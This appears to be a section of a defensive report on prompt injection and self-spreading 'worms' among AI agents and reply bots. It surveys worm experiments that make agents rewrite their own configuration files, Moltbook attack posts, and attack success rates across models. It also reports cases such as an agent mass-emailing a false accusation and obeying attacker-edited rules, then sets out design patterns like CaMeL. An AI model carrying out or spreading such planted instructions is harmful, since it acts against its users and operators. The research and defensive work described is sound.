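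*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) went further with a worm for OpenClaw. The researchers ran several unmodified OpenClaw agents on one machine in an isolated network. The agents shared no files and could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. An agent that was infected from the start tried to persuade a newcomer to change its set-up. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the newcomer wrote the worm's text into its own configuration file, carried out the attacker's command after a restart, and later passed the text on in response to an ordinary message.

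The text could arrive through a link to a web page, in a skill (an OpenClaw plug-in) from the public marketplace, or directly in a chat message. The attacker's command collected information about the computer, wasted its resources or fetched further orders from a website. The team tried every combination of route and command 50 times on each of five models, and the worm succeeded in 63% of the 2,250 trials.

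The attack succeeded 40% of the time against Kimi K2.5, the most resistant model, and 84% of the time against MiniMax M2.5, the least resistant. It succeeded 82% of the time through skills, 55% through direct messages and 51% through web links. The infected agent could try each newcomer up to three times, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt, whereas a post in a feed usually involves no such back-and-forth. The first attempt alone succeeded only 46% of the time on average.

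The team then let the worm spread on its own for up to five hops. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops and those that used web links averaged 4.1, because every agent received an exact copy from the same place. Chains that used direct messages averaged 3.0, because each agent retyped the text and it became vaguer and less commanding, until an order from a coordinator had turned into a suggestion from a colleague.

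To estimate growth, the team assumed that each agent contacts five others per cycle. This gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new cases per infected agent for MiniMax and 5 × 0.40 = 2 for Kimi. In their simulation of 40,000 agents, 37% to 58% were still infected even when owners cleaned up half of all infections every cycle. But five contacts is a guess, and the 84% comes from a quiet test channel. The researchers expect the worm to spread more slowly in real channels, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice an odd request.

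One existing OpenClaw setting stopped the worm in every trial. It runs the agent's tools inside a container, a sealed-off environment whose changes disappear at the end of the session. An agent in a container couldn't alter its real configuration file, so it had nothing to carry out or pass on later. The researchers checked whether agents passed the text on only in a later session, so an isolated agent might still repeat a message immediately. Restricting which commands an agent may run blocked the attacker's commands, but the agents still saved the text and spread it nearly as often as before. The researchers found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none had the container setting switched on.

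### Ideas that agents pass on

AgentWorm posed as a set-up procedure. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) studied whether agents would also adopt and spread beliefs. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The team had a language model write candidate texts, tested how well each one spread, and had the model revise the best ones over several generations.

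In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared programming project, and one had secret instructions to win the others over to an idea by private message. An agent counted as infected if its notes at the end clearly promoted the idea. Texts about AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Milder ideas spread more easily. One team of Haiku agents neglected its programming to design software for translating whale song, and planned to contact whale researchers even though it had no email. Ideas spread far less when the first agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to convince the rest.

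In the second setting, a chain, two agents exchanged messages for a short session, and then the software wiped their contexts and kept only their files. If the second agent had saved the text, it exchanged messages with a new agent, and so on. The researchers also used this setting to test texts that asked for an action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency or deleting the user's files. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy, was about as susceptible to these as the smaller Haiku. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers placed the text in its own personality file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent.

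How often the text spread depended heavily on where an agent saved it. Agents with the text in their personality file, which is part of the system prompt, infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. The second rate was lower mostly because those agents never mentioned the text. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* likewise found that a text's position in the context determines how easily it can turn an agent into a carrier.

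Over several hops, the original idea often faded, but agents kept passing something on. One text about American dominance originally included the claim that agents depended on the American technological ecosystem. Later in the chain, agents were telling each other that they depended on Linux. The texts that kept their content best included instructions to copy them word for word. In longer runs of 20 hops, some altered versions spread better than the originals. One of them had acquired a growing list of the agents that had passed it on.

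### Does a warning help?

Papadopoulos and colleagues found a simple defence, which was to add a short paragraph to the agents' personality file. It warned that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request both to do something and to pass the request on. None of the action texts spread to agents with this warning. The researchers then developed more than 150 new texts to get past it on Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond the first new agent. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its file.

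Warnings did much less against AgentWorm. The researchers tested security instructions that OpenClaw users had published. Even the strictest, which told agents never to change their own configuration files at an outsider's request, only reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. When the agent read the warning and the worm's text in the same file, it tended to follow whichever gave more concrete steps.

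The two results may be compatible. The successful warning described self-propagation, while the weaker ones concerned untrusted content and configuration files. The experiments also used different models, and AgentWorm could use the skill marketplace. Since neither team tried the other's warning, it isn't clear which difference mattered most. Adding a warning about requests to pass things on has almost no downside for an operator, but it would be unwise to rely on a warning alone.

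### Posts are harder to spread than messages

In both chain experiments, the infected agent could address its target directly. To test what would happen on a social network, Papadopoulos and colleagues built Clawstagram, a private imitation of Moltbook. They filled it with posts by six agents and put the hostile text in the newest post, where a new agent would see it. If the agent saved the text, the researchers wiped its context, moved the site's clock forward two hours and observed what it posted. They then showed that post to the next agent.

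The first step sometimes worked on both Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5. The second step never worked, despite long searches for a better text, even when the text was harmless and asked agents to create a file saying they were part of the network. Agents are more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts distract them. The agents that responded also rewrote the text in the style of the forum. One turned the request into a meditation on arriving in a pond, which gave the next reader little to copy.

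The researchers had more success only when they added ordinary malware. In this version, the post persuaded an agent to run an installation script, which overwrote the agent's personality file with an exact copy of the text. A single transmission then succeeded about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, but it didn't work on Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test longer chains.

Clawstagram was small, and its agents kept seeing the same few names, which may have made posting seem pointless to them. However, the hostile post was always at the top of the feed, an advantage few real posts have.

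### What happened on Moltbook?

The same team searched 1.4 million real Moltbook posts, published up to 18 March 2026, for text that had spread by itself. They removed a spam campaign for a token, which made up about half of the posts, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to look for attempts to make text spread this way. They found about 2,000 attempts by some 400 authors. The most prominent post asked agents to write about daily life with their human on a particular board, add the full invitation to all their future posts, and save this rule in memory.

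Many accounts repeated the invitation, but seven of them, posting in a regular, synchronised pattern, produced most of the traffic. A few apparently independent agents joined in. When the seven stopped, the others soon stopped too, so the invitation seems to have travelled one hop at most. Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion with its own installation command, lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. But other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing the command, and the religion may have appealed partly to the humans behind them.

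Other studies counted all kinds of attacks, including text that didn't ask agents to spread it. *Agents in the Wild*, which also searched for leaked keys, found 15,915 matches for attack patterns in nine days of posts and comments. It classed 61.5% as API injection, apparently text containing commands for online services, and 31.9% as social engineering, such as essays urging agents to free themselves from humans. Only 3.7%, or about 590, were prompt injection as the paper more narrowly defines it.

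In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security company 10a Labs classified 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. It labelled 18.28% of them harmful, but most of these were insults or manipulative rhetoric. It judged 3,378 posts (1.48%) malicious in a stricter sense. These included scams, attempts to collect API keys, commands to run on the owner's computer, untrusted skills to install, and offers of free model access that would have let a stranger read everything the agent sent.

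A few people can produce a large share of such posts. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to the same person published 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them within one minute. Of these, 1,884 contained a fake system message designed to make agents upvote and follow. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites another assessment that found 506 prompt injections in the first 72 hours, most of them from one actor. These counts are hard to reconcile, evidently because they depend on what each team collected and searched for. The one-day campaign alone was more than three times as large as Zhang's nine-day total for prompt injection.

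Attack posts also seem to have drawn some extra attention. In Zhang and colleagues' data, they received about twice as many comments as other posts (an average of 8.0 against 3.8). Their average score was about six times as high (309 against 51), but that overstates the difference in attention. Four posts, all of them social engineering, scored between 586,000 and 731,000 points each. Even if every one of the 15,915 matches had been a separate post, those four would account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. Scores on Moltbook are also easy to fake, and one widely discussed post included code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system.

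None of these figures measures how many agents the attacks compromised. Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, while 17.0% discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical question. But an agent can claim to have run a command without doing so, or run one without replying. 10a Labs states that it measured exposure, not consequences. To confirm a compromise, researchers would need records from the agents' own computers as well as public posts. The closest thing to a confirmed effect in these studies is that a few agents repeated the invitation to the board, which was harmless.

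### An agent that refused, and one that didn't

Agents sometimes recognise a request to spread an attack. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts and Discord access, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. One researcher asked an agent to publish an urgent system update on a simulated Moltbook. Encoded instructions in the update told other agents to email their identifiers to a stranger and spread a false report of a data wipe. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to distribute them. It refused again when the researcher put similar instructions in an image, and it dismissed more than 14 attempts to claim special authority with fake system tags.

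Another agent, Ash, was less careful. After the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and reported an emergency in which a named person was threatening violence. Ash sent the false accusation to its entire mailing list and beyond. It also tried to post on Moltbook, and failed only because its account happened to be suspended. In an earlier test, a researcher had persuaded Ash to follow rules in an outside document that the researcher could edit. Ash obeyed the new rules and also sent the document to another agent without being asked.

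These are single cases, so we can't estimate a success rate from them. But the refused request looked like an attack because of its encoded text and official tone, while the false accusation looked like an order from the owner. A request to copy something can look even more innocent. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, the AI agent it uses to search for attacks, had found self-replicating prompt injections against OpenAI's models. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, describes an email that got an assistant to quote the whole message in its reply by claiming this was needed for clerical reasons. The reply then carried the same instruction to the next reader. This worked on GPT-5.4-mini, and a more complicated attack through Slack worked on GPT-5.5.

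Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls and now trains new models against such attacks. The warning that worked well in *Mind Viruses* may work less well against the email, because an agent that quotes a message may not notice that it is passing anything on.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the laboratory results. The last column gives 1/p, the number of other agents each infected agent must reach before an outbreak can grow.

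| Experiment | How the text reached the next agent | Success per agent | Readers needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorm | Skill from the marketplace | 82% | More than 1.2 |
| AgentWorm | Direct message | 55% | More than 1.8 |
| *Mind Viruses*, chain | Direct message from an agent with the text in its personality file | 55% | More than 1.8 |
| *Mind Viruses*, chain | Direct message from an agent with the text in another file | 17% | More than 5.9 |
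| Clawstagram | Post that persuades an agent to run a script | About 60% on Gemini 3 Flash, 5% on GPT-5.4 | More than 1.7, or more than 20 |
| Clawstagram | Post alone | None at the second hop | No number was enough |

The rates are not strictly comparable because the teams defined success differently and used different models. Even so, direct contact helps an attack. A message arrives alone, seems to call for an answer, and lets its sender follow up, while a post competes with everything else in the feed.

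Writable configuration files also help a hostile post spread. Every successful worm for OpenClaw-style agents depended on the agent's ability to rewrite the instructions it reads at the start of each session. In 90 further AgentWorm trials, no agent ever removed the hostile text from the file, so it was still there after five restarts. Distributing the text through a marketplace, web page or script keeps it identical from the first agent to the tenth, whereas it degrades when agents have to retell it themselves.

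A reply bot on X has few of these weaknesses. If it can't edit its own instructions and keeps no notes, a hostile post can influence only its current reply. X also blocks most unsolicited automated replies, so to spread, the post would have to make each bot mention several others by handle. A filter that removes handles from replies would prevent this. Personal assistants are more exposed, but perhaps less through public feeds than through group chats and email, where an agent addresses others directly and its messages seem to come from someone they know.

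Attackers also have less reason to use a worm on a public network. As Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, anyone who can post on Moltbook can reach its agents directly, and flooding the site is easier than writing a text that spreads by itself. A worm is more useful for reaching an agent that outsiders can't contact, such as one inside a company that takes requests only from other agents.

A post can do a lot of damage without spreading. If 10,000 agents read it and 1% obey, the attacker gains 100 agents on the first day, even if none of them repeats it.

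## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

The 1% in that example was an assumption. Researchers measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts using hostile text that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates for models released in 2026 range from zero to more than 90%, largely because tests differ in how many tries the attacker gets and whether extra safeguards surround the model.

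### A public competition as the baseline

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran the competition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute helped design it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

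In each of the 41 scenarios, a user gave an agent a job, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages. The participant could write part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. In the inbox scenario, the participant tried to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. For most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer gave the user no sign of it. Ordinary code checked the action, and a separate judge scored the answer.

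The organisers added no safeguards, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants eventually found a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These rates count an attack as successful only if the model also hides the harmful action. They would be higher for a reply bot, whose harmful posts do damage in public without any need for concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 hid the action in about 24% of the cases where it took it, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate.

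Participants also found attacks that worked almost anywhere. One of them wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel. This template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The most successful general strategy was to forge the model's own reasoning, the same trick that Ye and colleagues found so effective. (Most of the models had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so forged reasoning may work differently when it is on.)

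Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An operator who uses a resistant model is therefore safe from many of the attacks in circulation that would work on a weaker one.

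### Newer models

All 13 models now have successors. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 report on the model's safety and ability tests, includes results from a follow-up to the competition. The follow-up has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Without added safeguards, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one try and 2.0% with 15. With 15 tries, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested those two through their public services, which may include their own safeguards.

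The broadest comparison of autumn 2026 models is *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor. PromptArmor hid attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks were designed to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate other systems. The table shows some of the results for five tries. PromptArmor gives one figure per model, not separate figures with and without safeguards.

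| Model | Developer | Attack success rate, five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% (±2.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% (±7.1) |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 72.9% (±6.3) |
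| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% (±4.0) |

The list does not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so this report uses the results for the most closely related models, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, as proxies. The margins of error of models ranked next to each other overlap, so the exact order at the top is uncertain.

Opus 5 appears in both tests, and attackers succeeded against it five times as often in PromptArmor's, with a third as many tries. PromptArmor based its attacks on recent real cases and used longer tasks, which may explain the difference. Both companies also have a stake in the results, since PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic sells the model. An operator can't assume that a success rate from one test will hold elsewhere.

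The kind of work an agent does matters as much. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test without safeguards, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a computer through its screen. Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model than Opus 5, did nearly as well as Opus 5 in the follow-up to the competition, with attacks on it succeeding 2.6% of the time when given 15 tries. In Anthropic's browser test, however, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards.

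Beam did poorly even though its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Beam is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, more than any other open-weight model with a comparable balance of safety and helpfulness. Training a model to refuse to explain how to make a weapon evidently doesn't teach it to ignore a stranger's instruction to forward a file, which looks harmless and is an attack only because it comes from a stranger.

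The Grok results are the most relevant to social media. Grok 4 was among the more resistant models when Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks on one model also worked on others, but Grok 4.5 came last in PromptArmor's test. Grok 4.7 regained much of the lost resistance. A new version can therefore be easier to hijack than an old one, and an operator whose bot updates automatically may not notice. However, PromptArmor tested the models on office tasks, and xAI may protect Grok's account on X with checks that the model alone lacks.

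OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, which come from the person talking to the model, from indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the model reads. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones in OpenAI's October tests. If these scores count single attempts against the model alone, indirect attacks succeeded almost 300 times as often as direct ones. A reply bot faces both kinds, because the mention addressed to it may contain a direct attack and the thread above may contain an indirect one.

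### What happens when an attacker keeps trying?

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1% per attempt, 15 attempts should succeed at least once about 38% of the time, but Anthropic measured 20.0%.

Other models show the same pattern. The table compares the formula with measured results, including figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

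| Model | One try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Possibly the developer's own |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% | None |

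The formula's result is always too high, and the gap grows with the number of tries. The attempts are evidently not independent, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated failure in one scenario suggests that the next attempt there will fail too. If one scenario in five is vulnerable, and each attempt succeeds 15.5% of the time on those scenarios and never on the others, the average for one try is 3.1%, the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol. After 15 tries, the attacker has broken 92% of the vulnerable scenarios but only 18% of all scenarios, which is close to the measured result.

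If a popular account receives 5,000 mentions a day and 1% of them are attacks, it faces 50 attempts a day, or 1,500 a month. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the operator should expect three successful attacks a month, and at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, about 46. These averages hold even if the attempts aren't independent, but the successes would then be spread less evenly, with many accounts having none and a few having a great many.

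An operator runs one account with one system prompt and one set of tools, which is in effect a single scenario. The operator can't tell from the test results whether that scenario is one of the vulnerable ones. If it is, strangers will probably find out, and then the average rate no longer applies. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. On a public account, anyone can see and copy a successful attack, so the chance of success per attempt could jump from 0.2% to 50% within an hour.

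On the other hand, most people who tease a bot are less skilled than contestants competing for prize money, and many will try tricks that current models recognise. The follow-up test used only attacks that had already worked on several models. The 0.2% rate may therefore overstate the average prankster's chance of success, though it probably understates the chance for a patient expert who studies the account.

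### No successful attacks in 129 scenarios

Anthropic's browser test is the best reason for optimism. Anthropic put hostile text in 129 web environments, allowed ten attempts in each, and ran the models in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded when a set of safeguards called auto mode was switched on. The Decoder headlined its report *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a striking result because OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

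Auto mode has two layers: a program that flags text the agent reads if it looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier that then blocks tool calls that seem dangerous. An attack has to get past both. Without these layers, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or in 15 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Auto mode also reduced the number of successful scenarios against Mythos 5 from 71 to none, so the safeguards account for much of the protection. But Opus 5 is also more resistant than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which was vulnerable in 81 scenarios without safeguards.

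An attack success rate of zero in a sample does not mean the true rate is zero. If 2.3% of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about one time in 20. When Opus 4.5 was new, an attacker trying many known techniques succeeded in 1.4% of attempts against Anthropic's browser extension with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

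A reply bot would also benefit less from auto mode than a browser agent does. If a browser agent asked to summarise a page tries to open the user's mailbox, the classifier can detect that the action doesn't fit the task. But a hijacked reply bot makes the same tool call as an uncompromised one, to publish a reply, so the classifier would have to judge the reply's wording, which is much harder.

The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader commented on the post that the paper Schneier relied on was about jailbreaks and did not prove that prompt injection is unavoidable. The reader accepted that it may always be possible to confuse models that process everything as a single stream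 of tokens, but thought other architectures might not have this weakness.

Schneier's distinction is the practical one for the models that operators can use today, although the reader is right that nobody has ruled out a different kind of model. A company that controls which documents its agent reads can test the cases it expects, but the operator of a reply bot has to deal with the general case because strangers choose what to write.

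### Why training and filters fall short

Developers train and test models on known attacks, so a model can do well on those tests and still fail against a new one. The best evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), which tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences, including extra instructions in the prompt, special training, and filters that screen incoming text. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and people in an online contest beat all twelve.

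Anthropic cites this study in the Opus 5 card and warns that tests with fixed attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without safeguards, it succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With the program that inspects incoming text turned on, those figures fell to 0.18% and four scenarios. These are good results, but Shade had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5. An attacker who could watch Opus 5 respond, as anyone can with a bot on X, might do better.

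More capable models also made better attackers in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), in which groups of AI agents attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, its agents consulted a shared leaderboard more often than weaker attackers did, so they moved to promising strategies sooner. They were also better at rewording an injection to avoid suspicion. A stranger with access to such a model doesn't need much skill to attack a chatbot. As attackers get better models, a measured success rate may be out of date within months, even if the defending model hasn't changed.

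Filters also struggle with good attacks, which lack the suspicious phrases of crude ones and resemble ordinary messages from a colleague or customer. OpenAI compares detecting a malicious input to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. For example, someone might tell a museum's bot that the dinosaur hall has closed because of a burst pipe and ask it to warn visitors. The bot should pass on the warning if the pipe has burst, but the same message is an attack if it hasn't. A filter that reads only the message can't tell the difference, however well its developers trained it.

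A filter must also be able to read what it checks. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) reported that researchers had got past both models' guardrails with encrypted instructions.

Filters also block harmless messages by mistake, and these errors add up on a busy account. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages. On the account with 5,000 mentions a day, it would stop 47 or 48 of the 50 attacks and let two or three through to the model. It would also leave about 50 harmless messages unanswered, slightly more than the number of attacks it stopped. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also block more harmless messages. The filter is still worthwhile, because the model may resist the attacks that get through, but it isn't enough on its own.

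### What the tests leave out

Nearly all these tests assume a trusted user who gives the agent a legitimate task. The attack arrives in an email or on a web page, and it succeeds if the agent acts against the user's wishes. A reply bot often has no trusted user in the conversation, so the model can't compare a suspicious sentence with what that user asked for. A model trained to follow its user and distrust everything else could do well in the tests and poorly on X.

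The closest published test to a social setting may be a set of 15 group-chat cases. *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a 100% attack success rate for all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists rates of 10.7% to 29.6% for the same models across the whole benchmark. Both pages describe them as base models, which suggests that no safeguards were added, and neither gives the number of tries. Fifteen cases on a secondary site are weak evidence, but they suggest that shared conversations need much more testing.

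In some respects, the tests make attacks too easy. Participants in the Gray Swan competition saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which tool call they needed to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks. Anthropic adds that real attackers can't usually practise on their target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. These points hold for a private email assistant but are weaker for a public bot, on which anyone can practise. The competition also allowed only one message per attack, while a stranger on X can build up to a request over a conversation.

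The tests also measure only whether a model follows a planted instruction. Seo and colleagues biased an agent's opinions with 7,000 comments that contained no instructions. No agent that read them made a forbidden tool call, so the competition would have counted each comment as a failed attack. An operator could choose the model with the lowest attack success rate and still have a bot that recommends whichever brand had the most fans posting in the thread.

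A reply that is harmless in itself can also cause damage when another program acts on it, as when Bankrbot paid out money because Grok had decoded a message. A judge who examined only Grok's answer would see an accurate translation and record no attack. To count the attack, a test would have to include every bot that acts on the first one's posts.

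## Which designs separate reading from acting?

Better models and filters make successful attacks rarer, but a busy account gets so many attempts that a few will probably succeed. Designers can assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and limit what a fooled model can do. Such a design must prevent any untrusted text the model reads from determining a consequential action or its target, whatever the model concludes. A consequential action is one that can do harm outside the conversation, such as a payment, a deletion or a public post.

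Ordinary code has to enforce this principle by controlling which text each model sees and which requests take effect.

### Six patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build an agent that resists prompt injection. They doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with today's language models, so all six restrict what the agent can do.

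The strictest design is the *action selector*. The model reads a request and picks from a list of actions the developer wrote in advance, and it never receives their results. The museum could write 30 answers to common questions. The model would read a visitor's post and output the number of an answer, and ordinary code would publish that answer. At worst, a hostile post could make the bot publish the wrong answer. But the bot couldn't answer a question nobody had anticipated or hold a conversation.

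With *plan-then-execute*, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to answer the latest question about school visits. The plan is to fetch the question and then reply to it. Hostile text in the question can change what the model writes in the reply, but it can't add a step that deletes posts. The fixed plan can also block legitimate actions. If the question turns out to be a complaint for the ticket office, the assistant can't forward it.

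The *map-reduce* design gives each post to a separate model, which has no tools and may return only a value in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Code or another model then combines the values. The museum could count complaints about its café this way. A hostile post could falsify only its own value, although a person with 100 accounts could falsify 100 values. The design works well for finding out what people are saying but badly for conversation, since no model sees a whole thread.

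In the *dual-model* pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools without reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. *Code-then-execute* extends this by having the privileged model write a complete program, which can contain conditions, loops and calls to a quarantined model. Both patterns let an account agent use what strangers wrote without following instructions in it. But the privileged model can't change its plan in response to a surprising post, and strangers can still influence any text that passes through the plan.

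*Context minimisation* removes untrusted text from the context once the model has extracted the necessary information. A model might reduce a visitor's post to a topic, "opening hours", and a day, "Tuesday". Software would then delete the post, look up the hours, and pass only the topic, day and hours to the model that writes the reply. Because that model never receives the post, it can't follow instructions in it or respond to other details, such as a mention of the visitor's daughter's birthday.

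Action selection and context minimisation suit reply bots best because they can protect against the person making the request. The other patterns assume that this person is trustworthy, but a reply bot takes requests from strangers. An operator can still use those patterns by writing one plan in advance and running it for every mention, so that a visitor's post never serves as the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to be enough.

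### From two models to CaMeL

Willison (2023) proposed the dual-model design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Its third part, the controller, is ordinary software that passes material between the models and runs the tools.

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the latest message to the museum. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the message, and the controller stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize `$VAR1`. The controller pastes the message into the quarantined model's context and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to display `$VAR2`. It has planned the whole task without receiving any text from the message or the summary. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can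 then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called the design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, identified another weakness. Willison (2025) explains it with the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so hostile text in them can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant would then follow the original plan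 but send the document to the attacker.

Their system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. A planner, the privileged model, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, describes two kinds of label, one for the sources of a value and one for the people who may read it. A value computed from another inherits that value's labels. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

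Suppose a museum employee tells such a system, "Thank everyone who asked about opening hours this week." The planner might write this program:

```
for post in get_mentions(days=7):
    asked = reader("Does this ask about opening hours?",
                   post.text, answer=yes_or_no)
    if asked:
        publish_reply(to=post.id,
                      text="Thank you for asking about our opening hours!")
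```

The system handles the request in five steps:

1. The planner reads the employee's sentence and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the program before the system has fetched any posts, and it never reads one.
2. The interpreter fetches the week's mentions. It labels the wording of each post as coming from its author. X assigned the post's number, so the author can't change it.
3. The interpreter gives each post to the reader, a quarantined model without tools, and accepts only yes or no as an answer.
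4. When the answer is yes, the program asks to publish a reply. The policy checks that the post's number came from X and that the planner wrote the text of the reply.
5. The interpreter sends the reply to X.

A mention might tell the bot to send every follower a link to a fake ticket shop. Even if the mention manipulates the reader, the reader can only answer yes or no. The worst result is an undeserved thank-you, which the mention's author could also have got by asking about opening hours. Someone with 1,000 accounts could get 1,000 thank-yous, so the policy should also limit the number of replies.

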